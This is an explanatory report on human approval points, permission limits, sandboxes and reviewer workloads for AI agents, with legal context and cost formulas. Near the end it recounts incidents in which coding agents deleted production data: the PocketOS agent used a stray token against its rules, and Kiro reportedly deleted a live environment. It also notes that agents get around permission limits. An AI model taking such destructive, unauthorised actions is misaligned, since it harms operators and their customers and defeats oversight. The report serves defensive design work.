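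Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as "a deliberate design principle" and not just as a temporary fix. In 15 of the 20 cases covered by their interviews, the agent did not have to respond in real time, and developers said an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. Waiting for a reviewer as well may be acceptable in such work, though it would not be in a phone conversation.

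A shortage of reviewers can also lead people to stop checking instead of tightening limits. Many users of coding agents have switched approvals off or written very broad allow rules, and nobody can read every command from five agents at once. Elsewhere, limits seem to stay in place because somebody is accountable for the result. Accountability also seems to explain some of the refusals in Salerno and colleagues' survey. Most respondents said they would *never* give an agent access to sensitive data. That answer doesn't depend on how often agents make mistakes, though people do change their minds.

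The evidence can't fully separate the three explanations, because the tasks that are easiest to check are also the ones on which models have improved most. Developers can train a model more easily when software can score its answers. A team setting its own limits can ask whether it would remove an approval point if the agent made half as many errors. If so, reliability was the obstacle. If the team would keep the approval point because a manager, a client or a regulator expects a named person to have decided, a better model will not remove the need for it.

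### Legal duties and official guidance

Few general rules require a person to approve each action an AI agent takes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal duty of human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, context and level of autonomy. The Act comes close to requiring approval in one case, remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

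Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Agents that issue retail refunds and most coding agents would normally fall outside them.

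Neither duty applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. The European Parliament approved the changes in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Parliament's research service in *AI Act*, an overview updated in October 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is August 2, 2028.

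The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was available. Until the others appear, a provider has to work out for itself what effective oversight means for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly provided more time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

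Singapore's guidance on agents is more detailed but not legally binding. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organizations to limit an agent's tools and data from the start and to define the points at which a person must approve. It also calls for people to remain accountable for what the agent does. The guidance is closer than Article 14 to the decisions an engineering team has to make, because it names approval points as a tool and lets the organization choose where to put them.

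The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting of researchers, companies and governments that May. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing risk. Principle 10 is human oversight, and there are separate principles for interruptibility (being able to stop an agent) and legibility (being able to understand what it is doing). The distinction is useful because a company can make an employee responsible for an agent that the employee has no means of stopping or understanding. Bengio and colleagues also warn that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which may make it hard for people to verify the oversight. The principles are not binding, and the evidence behind them varies in maturity.

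Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such a requirement. Its position is still compatible with Article 14, which requires that people be able to intervene but does not specify how often they must.

Rules for particular industries can be stricter about who decides. Since January 1, 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. The law does not stop a clinic from using an agent to prepare its request, as in Pan and colleagues' insurance case. But the insurer cannot let its own agent refuse the treatment alone, however accurate the agent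 is.

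## Deciding which actions need a person

The law seldom determines which of an agent's actions a person must approve, outside special cases such as an insurer's refusal of treatment, so the company running the agent has to decide. It can list what the agent can do, rate each action, and compare the loss a check would prevent with the cost of the check. The hard parts are estimating how many mistakes reviewers would catch and recognizing the few actions for which an average loss is the wrong measure.

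### Sorting the agent's actions

The list should cover every tool the agent can call, with separate entries where one tool can do things with very different consequences. A refund tool needs at least two entries, because a $20 refund and a $300 refund carry different risks. The team then rates each entry on four points:

- reversibility
- reach, counted over a whole day's work as well as for one call
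- possible loss, including the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one
- whether the user clearly asked for the action

A clear request makes it less likely that the agent is exceeding what the user wanted. It is weaker evidence in customer service, because the customer doesn't bear the cost. A customer who clearly asks for a $300 refund may still not be owed the money. The request also has to come from the user, not from something the agent reads. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the company's browser agent from carrying out instructions from emails or web pages.

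The ratings lead to one of four decisions: allow the action, allow it and check afterwards, ask first, or forbid it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the software first block anything on the forbidden list, then run anything on the allowed list, and send everything else to a person. A broad allow rule therefore can't override a prohibition, and a new tool requires approval until someone classifies it. These three steps leave out checking afterwards, which is useful for reversible actions whose mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

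For the online shop, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Possible loss | Did the customer ask? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | It changes nothing, but the agent sees personal data | One customer | Small | Yes, in effect | Allow |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | One order | The price of the goods | Yes | Allow, and check before the parcel leaves |
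| Refund $20 | Only if the customer cooperates | One customer | $20 | Yes | Allow |
| Refund $300 | Only if the customer cooperates | One customer | $300 | Yes | Ask first |
| Email every buyer of a recalled kettle | No | Thousands of people | Wrong safety advice | No | Ask first |
| Delete customer records | Perhaps, from a backup | Every customer | The shop's records | No | Forbid |

The shop allows the $20 refund even though it is hard to undo. Under a simpler rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Taken literally, this rule would stop the shop's agent before every refund and every email. Irreversibility is a good reason to ask before deleting data, but for small payments the size of the loss matters more.

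The categories of actions shouldn't be too fine, because someone has to maintain them. A team could start with about a dozen and split one only when its records show that the category mixes safe and risky actions.

Google and Anthropic treat some of the same actions differently in their browser agents. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a feature that shops, books and fills in forms for the user. The user reviews a plan before the work starts, and must confirm before Gemini, Google's model, sends a message, submits a web form, changes the user's data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. The user may have to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Anthropic prohibits its browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files in every mode,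 including "Skip all approvals".

In both products, a person is supposed to make the final payment. This is stricter than an approval point, and it lets the buyer see the real price and quantity on the shop's own checkout page instead of relying on the agent's description.

These safeguards depend at least partly on the model recognizing what it is about to do. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" before such actions, and lists completing a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes. A shop has a more dependable option because it controls its own payment account. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes controls in Stripe's own system that can pause or block a refund above a set amount, or any action taken with an agent's credentials. These controls can also respond to the number of requests in a given period, which would catch an agent that issues fifty $90 refunds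 in an hour.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Without a check, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. A reviewer with catch rate *d* prevents *d* × *p* × *L* of that loss on average. If each check costs *c*, checking pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*d* × *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the refund agent's refunds are wrong, that a wrong refund costs the shop the full amount, and that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1.50. Checking breaks even at a refund of 1.50 / (0.8 × 0.02), or about $94. Checking the $60 kettle refund would prevent an average loss of 96 cents, which is less than the check costs, so the shop should let it through. Checking a $300 refund would prevent an average loss of $4.80, so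 that check is worth making.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate. At 13.6%, a figure from research on how well people review approval requests, the break-even point rises to about $550, and checking the $300 refund would prevent an average loss of only 82 cents. A shop that assumed 80% and got 13.6% would lose money on every check of a refund between $94 and $550, while believing those refunds were under control. A shop can estimate its own catch rate by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers stop, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

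Checks have other costs too. Honest customers wait longer, and reviewers sometimes refuse a refund that the shop owes. If *w* is the cost of the delay, *f* the false alarm rate and *V* the cost of wrongly refusing a valid refund, the condition becomes

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *w* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *V*.

If the delay costs 50 cents, the false alarm rate is 2% and each wrongful refusal costs $10, the break-even point rises from $94 to about $137 at the higher catch rate, and from about $550 to $807 at the lower one. The $10 is probably too low if a wrongly refused customer never comes back.

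When the approver is also the user, as with a browser agent, the interruption itself is a major burden. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts it separately from the effort of answering a question and from any loss of privacy. Approval also causes delay, which *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts separately from the reviewer's labor. Its penalty for waiting rises with the length of the queue, since a request sent to a busy reviewer also holds up the requests behind it.

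The formula assumes that small and large refunds are equally likely to be wrong, but dishonest customers who learn that the shop checks refunds above $94 will ask for $90. If 5% of the refunds just below the limit are then wrong, the break-even point for that group falls to $37.50. The shop can make the limit harder to exploit by keeping it private and reviewing some smaller refunds at random.

The formula also treats each action separately, although one unchecked mistake can cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect. If *a* is the share of actions that run without review and *h* the expected harm from one of them, the average cost per action is

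(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + *βa*),

where *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the answer is all or nothing: review everything when *h* exceeds *c*, and otherwise nothing. If they do spread, the cheapest policy can lie in between. In the book's example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so no check would pay by itself, but the total cost is lowest when a person reviews about a fifth of the actions. That result implies a *β* of about 1.3, meaning that full autonomy would more than double the harm per action. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so with real reviewers the best share to review would be smaller.

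### Thresholds in live systems

Finance departments already use limits of this kind. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* describes an agent that checks employees' expenses against their company's policy. The company chooses when the agent can approve an expense alone. Ramp gives the example of a $1,000 limit. The company can also restrict automatic approval to certain departments, merchants or types of spending, and require a person to decide whenever the agent is uncertain or recommends rejection.

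With the shop's $1.50 checks and 80% catch rate, a $1,000 limit would make sense only if about one approval in 530 were wrong and the company lost the whole amount each time. But a company can recover money more easily from employees than from customers, and a Ramp reviewer can request repayment. If the company gets back 90% of what it wrongly approves, a $1,000 mistake costs it $100, and the same limit fits an error rate of about 2%. Because refunds are harder to recover, a shop shouldn't copy an expense limit for them, even if its agent is equally accurate.

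In insurance, a wrong refusal may do more harm than a wrong payment. Allianz uses a group of agents in Australia to handle claims for food that spoiled during power cuts and storms. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, these agents cut the processing time for claims under AUD 500 from about seven days to less than one, and potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Having a person review potential rejections makes sense for small claims, because a wrong payment costs the insurer at most a few hundred dollars. A wrong refusal can leave someone without money they need after a storm, and that person may not know how to challenge it.

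Allianz's accounts differ on who approves the payments. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a person making the payment decision on a claim after the agents have finished, while the other page, last updated in March 2026, mentions human review only for rejections. Allianz may have changed the process, or one of the pages may be incomplete. The difference matters to anyone copying the arrangement, because an employee handles every claim in the first version but only the likely refusals in the second.

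Some approval points in customer service don't depend on an amount. Perrott explains in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* that companies using Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, can make it pause at a chosen step until an employee makes a decision, for example about a request that raises compliance questions. Fin then continues the same conversation.

### When the calculation should not decide

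The average loss per action can be small even when one possible loss would ruin the company. If each of the shop agent's actions had a one-in-ten-million chance of setting off refunds for every past order, at a cost of $5 million, the expected loss per action would be 50 cents. A $1.50 check would not pay for itself even if it caught every such error. But at 2,000 actions a day, or 730,000 a year, the shop would have about a 7% chance of such a loss every year.

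Reviewing every action would be a poor remedy because it would cost about $1.1 million and, at an 80% catch rate, still leave a risk of about 1.5% a year. A daily limit on total refunds, enforced by the payment system, would cost very little and prevent a loss of that size. For rare disasters, a team should therefore try to make the action impossible before considering human review.

Some researchers build this concern into the decision rule. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is below a set limit and no greater than the loss from not acting. The probability of a loss above that limit must also be small enough. *Proactive Service Agents* also caps the probability of severe loss.

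Teams can't measure very small probabilities from a short record. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. If such an error costs $50,000, the expected loss could be as much as $15 per action, ten times the cost of the check. A clean record of this length doesn't justify removing an approval point that protects against a large loss.

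Legal duties are another exception. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for building rules into agent software, shows why penalizing a violation may not prevent it. Suppose an action earns $10 when it is legal and incurs a $1 million penalty when it breaks the law. The action still looks profitable if the chance of a violation is below about one in 100,000. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but never to zero. *SARC* therefore has the software enforce hard legal limits before it weighs any benefit.

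The argument applies to violations that happen by chance. Some laws require a licensed physician to make a decision, as California's does for insurers' refusals of care. Under such a law, every refusal an agent makes alone is a violation, so the company has no probability to weigh.

### How many requests reviewers can handle

A threshold also determines the reviewers' workload. If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 8% go to a person for three minutes each, the 160 requests would take eight hours to review, which is one employee's entire working day.

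The 8% is only an example, and real shares may be higher. When Ramp launched its expense agent, it said that 10–15% of transactions need human judgement. At the shop's volume, that would mean 10 to 15 hours of review a day. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* reports that the company's agents approve three out of four expenses that comply with policy and send the rest to a manager. If a quarter of the shop's actions went to a person, the reviews would take 25 hours a day.

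Even eight hours of work is too much for one eight-hour shift, because requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer with spare time can clear a sudden cluster of requests during the next quiet period. A reviewer who is almost fully occupied has hardly any quiet periods, so each cluster adds to the backlog from the last one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this kind of work. With one reviewer, it gives

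average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × variability × average review time,

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. The variability factor is 0.5 if every review takes exactly as long as the others. It is 1 under a common assumption in which many reviews are short and a few are long, which the table uses.

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Requests in eight hours | Average wait before review |
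|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 128 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 144 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 152 | 57 minutes |
| 100% | 160 | Grows without limit |

Going from 128 requests to 152 adds 19% to the work but makes the average wait almost five times as long. These are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning might not reach 57 minutes before the end of the day. But a product recall or a storm brings many requests at once, which can make waits much longer than the formula predicts.

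If a second reviewer shares the 160 requests, the average wait falls sharply, to about one minute according to the version of the formula in *SARC*. Each reviewer would be free for half of the day, so this works best if they have other tasks they can interrupt.

The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In *SARC*'s worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software denies it if no decision arrives. Approving it by default would remove the check when reviewers were busiest. But denial isn't always the safe choice. If an agent's request to freeze a stolen bank card expired, the card would stay usable.

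A time limit also requires enough reviewers to meet it. If the shop set a ten-minute limit and had one reviewer who was busy 80% of the time, about 41% of requests would wait longer than ten minutes. The share would be somewhat lower if expired requests left the queue.

Long queues can also make reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer minimizing total cost responds to congestion by letting more low-risk and medium-risk work through unread and spending less time on the rest. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means a team can't assume its catch rate will stay at 80% when requests double.

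Shorter reviews can still be worthwhile if the team chooses them deliberately. In the model, each additional minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before. If a three-minute review catches 80% of errors, and longer reviews could eventually catch them all, a 90-second review catches about 55%. The shorter review costs 75 cents and breaks even on a refund of $68, compared with $94 for the full review. It gives the better return on refunds up to about $150, and above that the full three minutes are worth the extra cost.

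*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Writing clearer rules may be less of a burden than any of these. Ramp found that companies with vague expense policies had about twice as many expenses sent to a person as companies with clear ones. Among customers who had used Ramp's agent for at least six months, the share of cases in which it was unsure fell by about 60% between the first month and the sixth. That figure leaves out companies that stopped using the agent sooner, and Ramp sells the product. Still, it is plausible that clearer rules help, because an agent can't apply a rule such as "reasonable meals" with confidence until someone gives it an amount.

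### Where to put the check

A team that has decided to involve a person can do so at several points in the work.

| Place for the check | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | One decision, before anything has happened | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and anything the agent learns later |
| Each action | It can stop any single harmful step | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
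| The sandbox boundary | The agent works freely inside | Damage to whatever is inside the sandbox |
| The finished result | One review of the whole task | Effects that have already happened and don't show in the result |
| A random sample | It measures the error rate at low cost | Most individual errors |
| Low-confidence cases | Reviewers see the cases most likely to be wrong | Errors that the agent is confident about |

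A plan is worth reviewing if the agent has to keep to it. In the older version of the side panel for Anthropic's browser agent, the plan lists the websites the agent will use, and the agent has to ask before it visits any others. The newer version has no plan stage, and in its manual mode the agent asks before each action instead. Even a binding plan leaves details open. A person who approves a plan to "add a kettle to the cart" can't tell from it whether the agent will add one kettle or ten, and Google lists wrong quantities among the mistakes Gemini can make.

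Asking before every action would catch the ten kettles if the user were still reading the requests. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that the weakness of this approach is approval fatigue, because the requests all start to feel the same. He points to OpenAI's Codex, where a reviewer model can approve or reject requests that arise at the sandbox boundary.

Boundary checks suit coding because most of the work is editing inside the sandbox. They help much less in customer service, where nearly everything useful an agent does, such as paying a refund or sending an email, affects someone outside.

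Reviewing only the finished result has a similar limitation. A developer can read a completed code change before anyone uses it, but a restaurant booking can look perfect even if the agent gave the user's phone number to three other websites while making it.

A random sample is mainly useful for estimating *p*, but it is slow when errors are rare. If the shop reviews 1% of its 2,000 daily actions, it checks 20 a day. A type of error that affects one action in a thousand happens about twice a day, but appears in the sample only about once every 50 days.

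Confidence scores help if they separate actions that are likely to be wrong from those that aren't. At an error rate of 2%, 40 of the 2,000 actions are wrong. If 24 of those errors are among the 160 actions with the lowest scores, the error rate is 15% in that group and about 0.9% in the rest. The break-even point for a refund then falls to $12.50 in the low-scoring group and rises to about $216 in the rest. Reviewers who saw only the low-scoring group would stop about 19 of the 40 errors, because 16 would never reach them and they would miss a fifth of the other 24.

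The shop could combine several of these checks by requiring approval for low-scoring refunds above $12.50 and for all refunds above $216, and by having someone read 20 of the remaining actions each day. Reading them would take an hour and would show whether errors still tended to get low confidence scores.

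## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Restricting the agent's permissions reduces the number of requests a reviewer has to answer, because nobody needs to approve an action the agent cannot take. Suppose 40 of the shop's 160 daily requests are for refunds larger than the order total, or to a card other than the one used for the order. If the payment system rejects these automatically, the remaining 120 requests take up six hours of the reviewer's day instead of eight, and the average wait settles at about nine minutes instead of growing without limit. The rule also blocks some valid refunds, since a customer whose old card has expired now has to ask an employee.

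Limiting permissions also makes it safer to let the agent take other actions without asking. If a coding agent can change only the files in one project, a wrong command can damage only that project, and the user can stop approving commands one at a time. In Anthropic's internal testing, a sandbox for Claude Code cut approval requests by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

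In May 2026, Anthropic gave another reason for relying on fixed limits: any probabilistic check will sometimes miss a harmful action. Fixed limits don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they can still have gaps. Anthropic's engineers write that many of their most surprising security failures occurred in their work on these limits.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same month, gives a detailed example of how the company restricts its coding agent when its own staff use it. The configuration includes most of the layers described here, but not delayed deletion.

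### Separate credentials with a narrow scope

An agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to use most company systems. Letting it use its operator's credentials is easiest, but then it can do everything the operator can. A separate credential can be limited to the rights the task requires. The shop's agent could have a payment key that lets it refund existing orders but not send money anywhere else, and a database login that doesn't let it delete customer records.

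One team Pan and colleagues interviewed gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, so that employees can't use the agent to reach files they aren't allowed to open. The team finds this hard to enforce, because the agent can get around the restriction when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

OpenAI keeps the credentials for Codex and its connected tools in the operating system's protected password store. Employees can log in only through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so the workspace's controls and logs cover their use of Codex. These measures protect the credentials but don't limit what each credential allows.

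A stronger measure is to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. The cloud version of Codex uses any passwords it needs while preparing the work environment and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code on the web, the agent holds a limited credential that works only with a relay program outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. The relay checks each request, for example that it sends code to the permitted branch, before attaching the real credential.

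Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that an agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. The agent can still misuse whatever the relay allows.

The drawback of separate credentials is mostly administrative work. Someone has to create, renew and cancel one for each agent or task. If a credential is too narrow, the task fails partway through, and the quickest fix is to issue a broader one.

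### Read-only access

Six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read data but not change it. One of these agents investigates failures in live computer systems and leaves the repairs to engineers. Nobody has to approve each query, because no query can change the system. The study also describes custom tools, apparently from the same case, that sit between the agent and the live systems. The agent can use only the operations that developers built into those tools, which hide how the underlying systems work.

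Barring an agent from making changes protects strongly against damage, but engineers then have to make even trivial repairs themselves. If a service fails at night and only needs a restart, it stays down until someone wakes up to restart it.

Read-only access also does little to protect confidentiality. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of 29 respondents said their deployed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data. A health care agent that can read patient records and send messages can leak those records without changing any of them.

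### The sandbox

OpenAI lets its employees run Codex in a sandbox where it can only read files, or in one where it can also change files in chosen folders. It doesn't allow a third mode, which removes the sandbox. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to programs that the agent starts. This makes a sandbox especially useful for the many people whose allow rules let an agent run any Python program, because the program still can't write outside the chosen folders. Codex has to ask before going beyond these limits, and at OpenAI a reviewer model can answer some of these requests.

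Even a restricted agent may be able to change many projects. For example, OpenAI's sample configuration lets Codex write anywhere in an employee's development folder. This avoids approval requests when a task involves several projects, but a mistake can damage projects unrelated to the task. Codex makes a project's version history read-only, which would help a team recover from such a mistake. However, OpenAI's documentation describes this protection only for a history at the top level of a writable folder, so a team copying the setting would need to check whether it covers every project inside.

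A sandbox may also cover only part of the agent. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but not the agent's file-editing tools or connected services. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine (a separate simulated computer) covers those too. Similarly, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the code it writes in a virtual machine, but Anthropic explains that it reads and edits documents directly on the user's computer, in folders the user has connected. For someone working on contracts or spreadsheets, the choice of folders is therefore a more important limit than the virtual machine.

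Sandboxes take some work to set up. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra software packages, according to Anthropic. Codex's sandbox may not work inside Docker, a widely used container system. In that case, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to restrict what Codex can reach and running Codex with its own sandbox turned off. This setup is only as safe as the container, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

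The option that switches off both the sandbox and the approvals is nicknamed "yolo", for "you only live once". It is convenient when the sandbox keeps blocking a user's task, but it also removes both protections from everything else the agent does in that session.

### The network list

A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read. An agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then connect to any server.

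OpenAI's network list allows expected destinations, such as its own domains and Microsoft's login service. It blocks Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex searches the web through an index of pages OpenAI has already collected instead of opening live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a prompt injection to the agent, but a page in the index could still contain one.

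A list of permitted network destinations limits where an agent can send data, but not what it sends. An agent that can upload files to a code-sharing site may be able to upload them to an attacker's account there. Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures involving permitted network routes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

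The main drawback of network limits is that each unfamiliar download site can stop the work until someone approves it. A frustrated user may then add a single rule that allows every public site not specifically blocked. OpenAI advises users to prefer narrower rules. Its own staff use Codex's logs to see how often the limits block the agent or trigger a request, and where the settings need adjusting.

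### Rules for single commands

OpenAI also sorts shell commands by their opening words. Employees' agents can, without asking, view proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and run three inspection commands for Kubernetes, a system that runs live services across many machines. The rules allowing these commands don't cover Kubernetes commands that delete things, because those begin with different words. This lets engineers investigate faults quickly without letting the agent change the service freely.

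The rules check the text of a command, which doesn't always show what the command will do. One of the three Kubernetes commands, "get", can also display passwords stored in the system if the user's credential permits it, so a team that copies this rule still needs a narrow credential. Prohibiting a command doesn't block other ways of doing the same thing. A rule in OpenAI's documentation forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but a Python program can delete the same files without using it.

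Command rules are best used to reduce interruptions within limits that another layer enforces. They need regular updates because developers adopt new tools. If the list of allowed commands is too short, users get many approval requests and write broad rules of their own, as many Claude Code users have done.

### Settings that users cannot override

A company can prevent some of this by setting limits centrally. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. If an employee tries to start Codex without a sandbox and the requirements forbid it, Codex switches to a permitted mode and notifies the employee. The company can also set rules that forbid a command or require approval for it, and an employee's own allow rules can't override them. It can also block Codex from reading files that often contain passwords.

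OpenAI uses requirements for its own staff, but a company copying the approach should know about three gaps:

- Codex can download requirements from OpenAI's servers. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without them. A company can reduce this risk by also installing a requirements file on each computer.
- If an employee belongs to two groups with different requirements, Codex applies only the first matching set. A limit that appears only in the second set has no effect.
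- When Codex runs directly on Windows, the block on reading password files doesn't apply to programs started from the command line.

Central settings also make exceptions slower, because an administrator has to approve them. If approval takes days, employees may switch to another agent or a personal account, where none of the company's limits apply.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion limits the damage when the other layers fail. The system hides the data immediately but keeps it for a set period, during which someone can restore it.

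Companies outside the software industry also need to limit what agents can do. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

Delaying deletion means that a company pays to store data it no longer wants, and a customer who asks it to erase personal data has to wait longer. The delay helps only if someone notices the loss in time and the delay applies to every way an agent can delete the data. At Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, the delay did not apply to all of them.

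### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. In a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the service when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the database with a single request that took nine seconds.

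The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. This supports Crane's claim that the rules were in place, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote the explanation after the event.

Rental companies had customers arriving the next morning and no record of their bookings. The most recent backup Crane could use was three months old, because Railway kept its newer backups in the same volume as the data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company also kept separate backups for disasters. Railway recovered the database, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's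 April 27 confirmation.

Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but that its design made it too easy to create one with access to the whole account.

Abdelwahab describes these narrower tokens as restricting where an agent can act, but not which actions it can take there. Railway also supports OAuth, a login method that lets a user grant specific permissions to an outside application, but the post doesn't say whether those permissions can separate managing web addresses from deleting data. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token limited to that environment might still have let the agent delete the database, while a token that could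 only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

| Layer | Would it have helped PocketOS? |
|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Yes, if it allowed only changes to web addresses |
| Credential kept away from the agent | Yes, unless the agent found another one |
| Read-only access | Yes, but the token could not then have managed web addresses |
| Sandbox | Only if it stopped the agent from reading the file that held the token |
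| Network list | Yes, if it excluded Railway, but PocketOS may have needed that connection |
| Rule for web requests | It could have paused the request, but the approver would have seen a volume's ID number and no mention of live data |
| Settings users cannot override | Only by keeping one of the other limits in place |
| Delayed deletion | It would not have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS could have reversed it |

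Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made in its web dashboard. The agent used the API, the interface for other software, where deletion was immediate. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the backups. That delay would have spared PocketOS most of the disruption, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company closed at weekends could still lose its data.

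Abdelwahab also recommends a newer way of connecting agents to Railway, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the tools with an old token it finds on the computer, as happened here. The post's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. A team that adopts it should also cancel its old tokens.

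### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a similar case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and one service used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers had not gotten a second person's approval, which the company normally required.

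Amazon disputed this account. It attributed the outage to user error in configuring a role (a set of access rights) and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Afterwards the company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

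Employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

A narrower role for the engineer would have prevented the December outage under either Amazon's account or the Financial Times's. Amazon told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to delete it, and the broad role made that possible.

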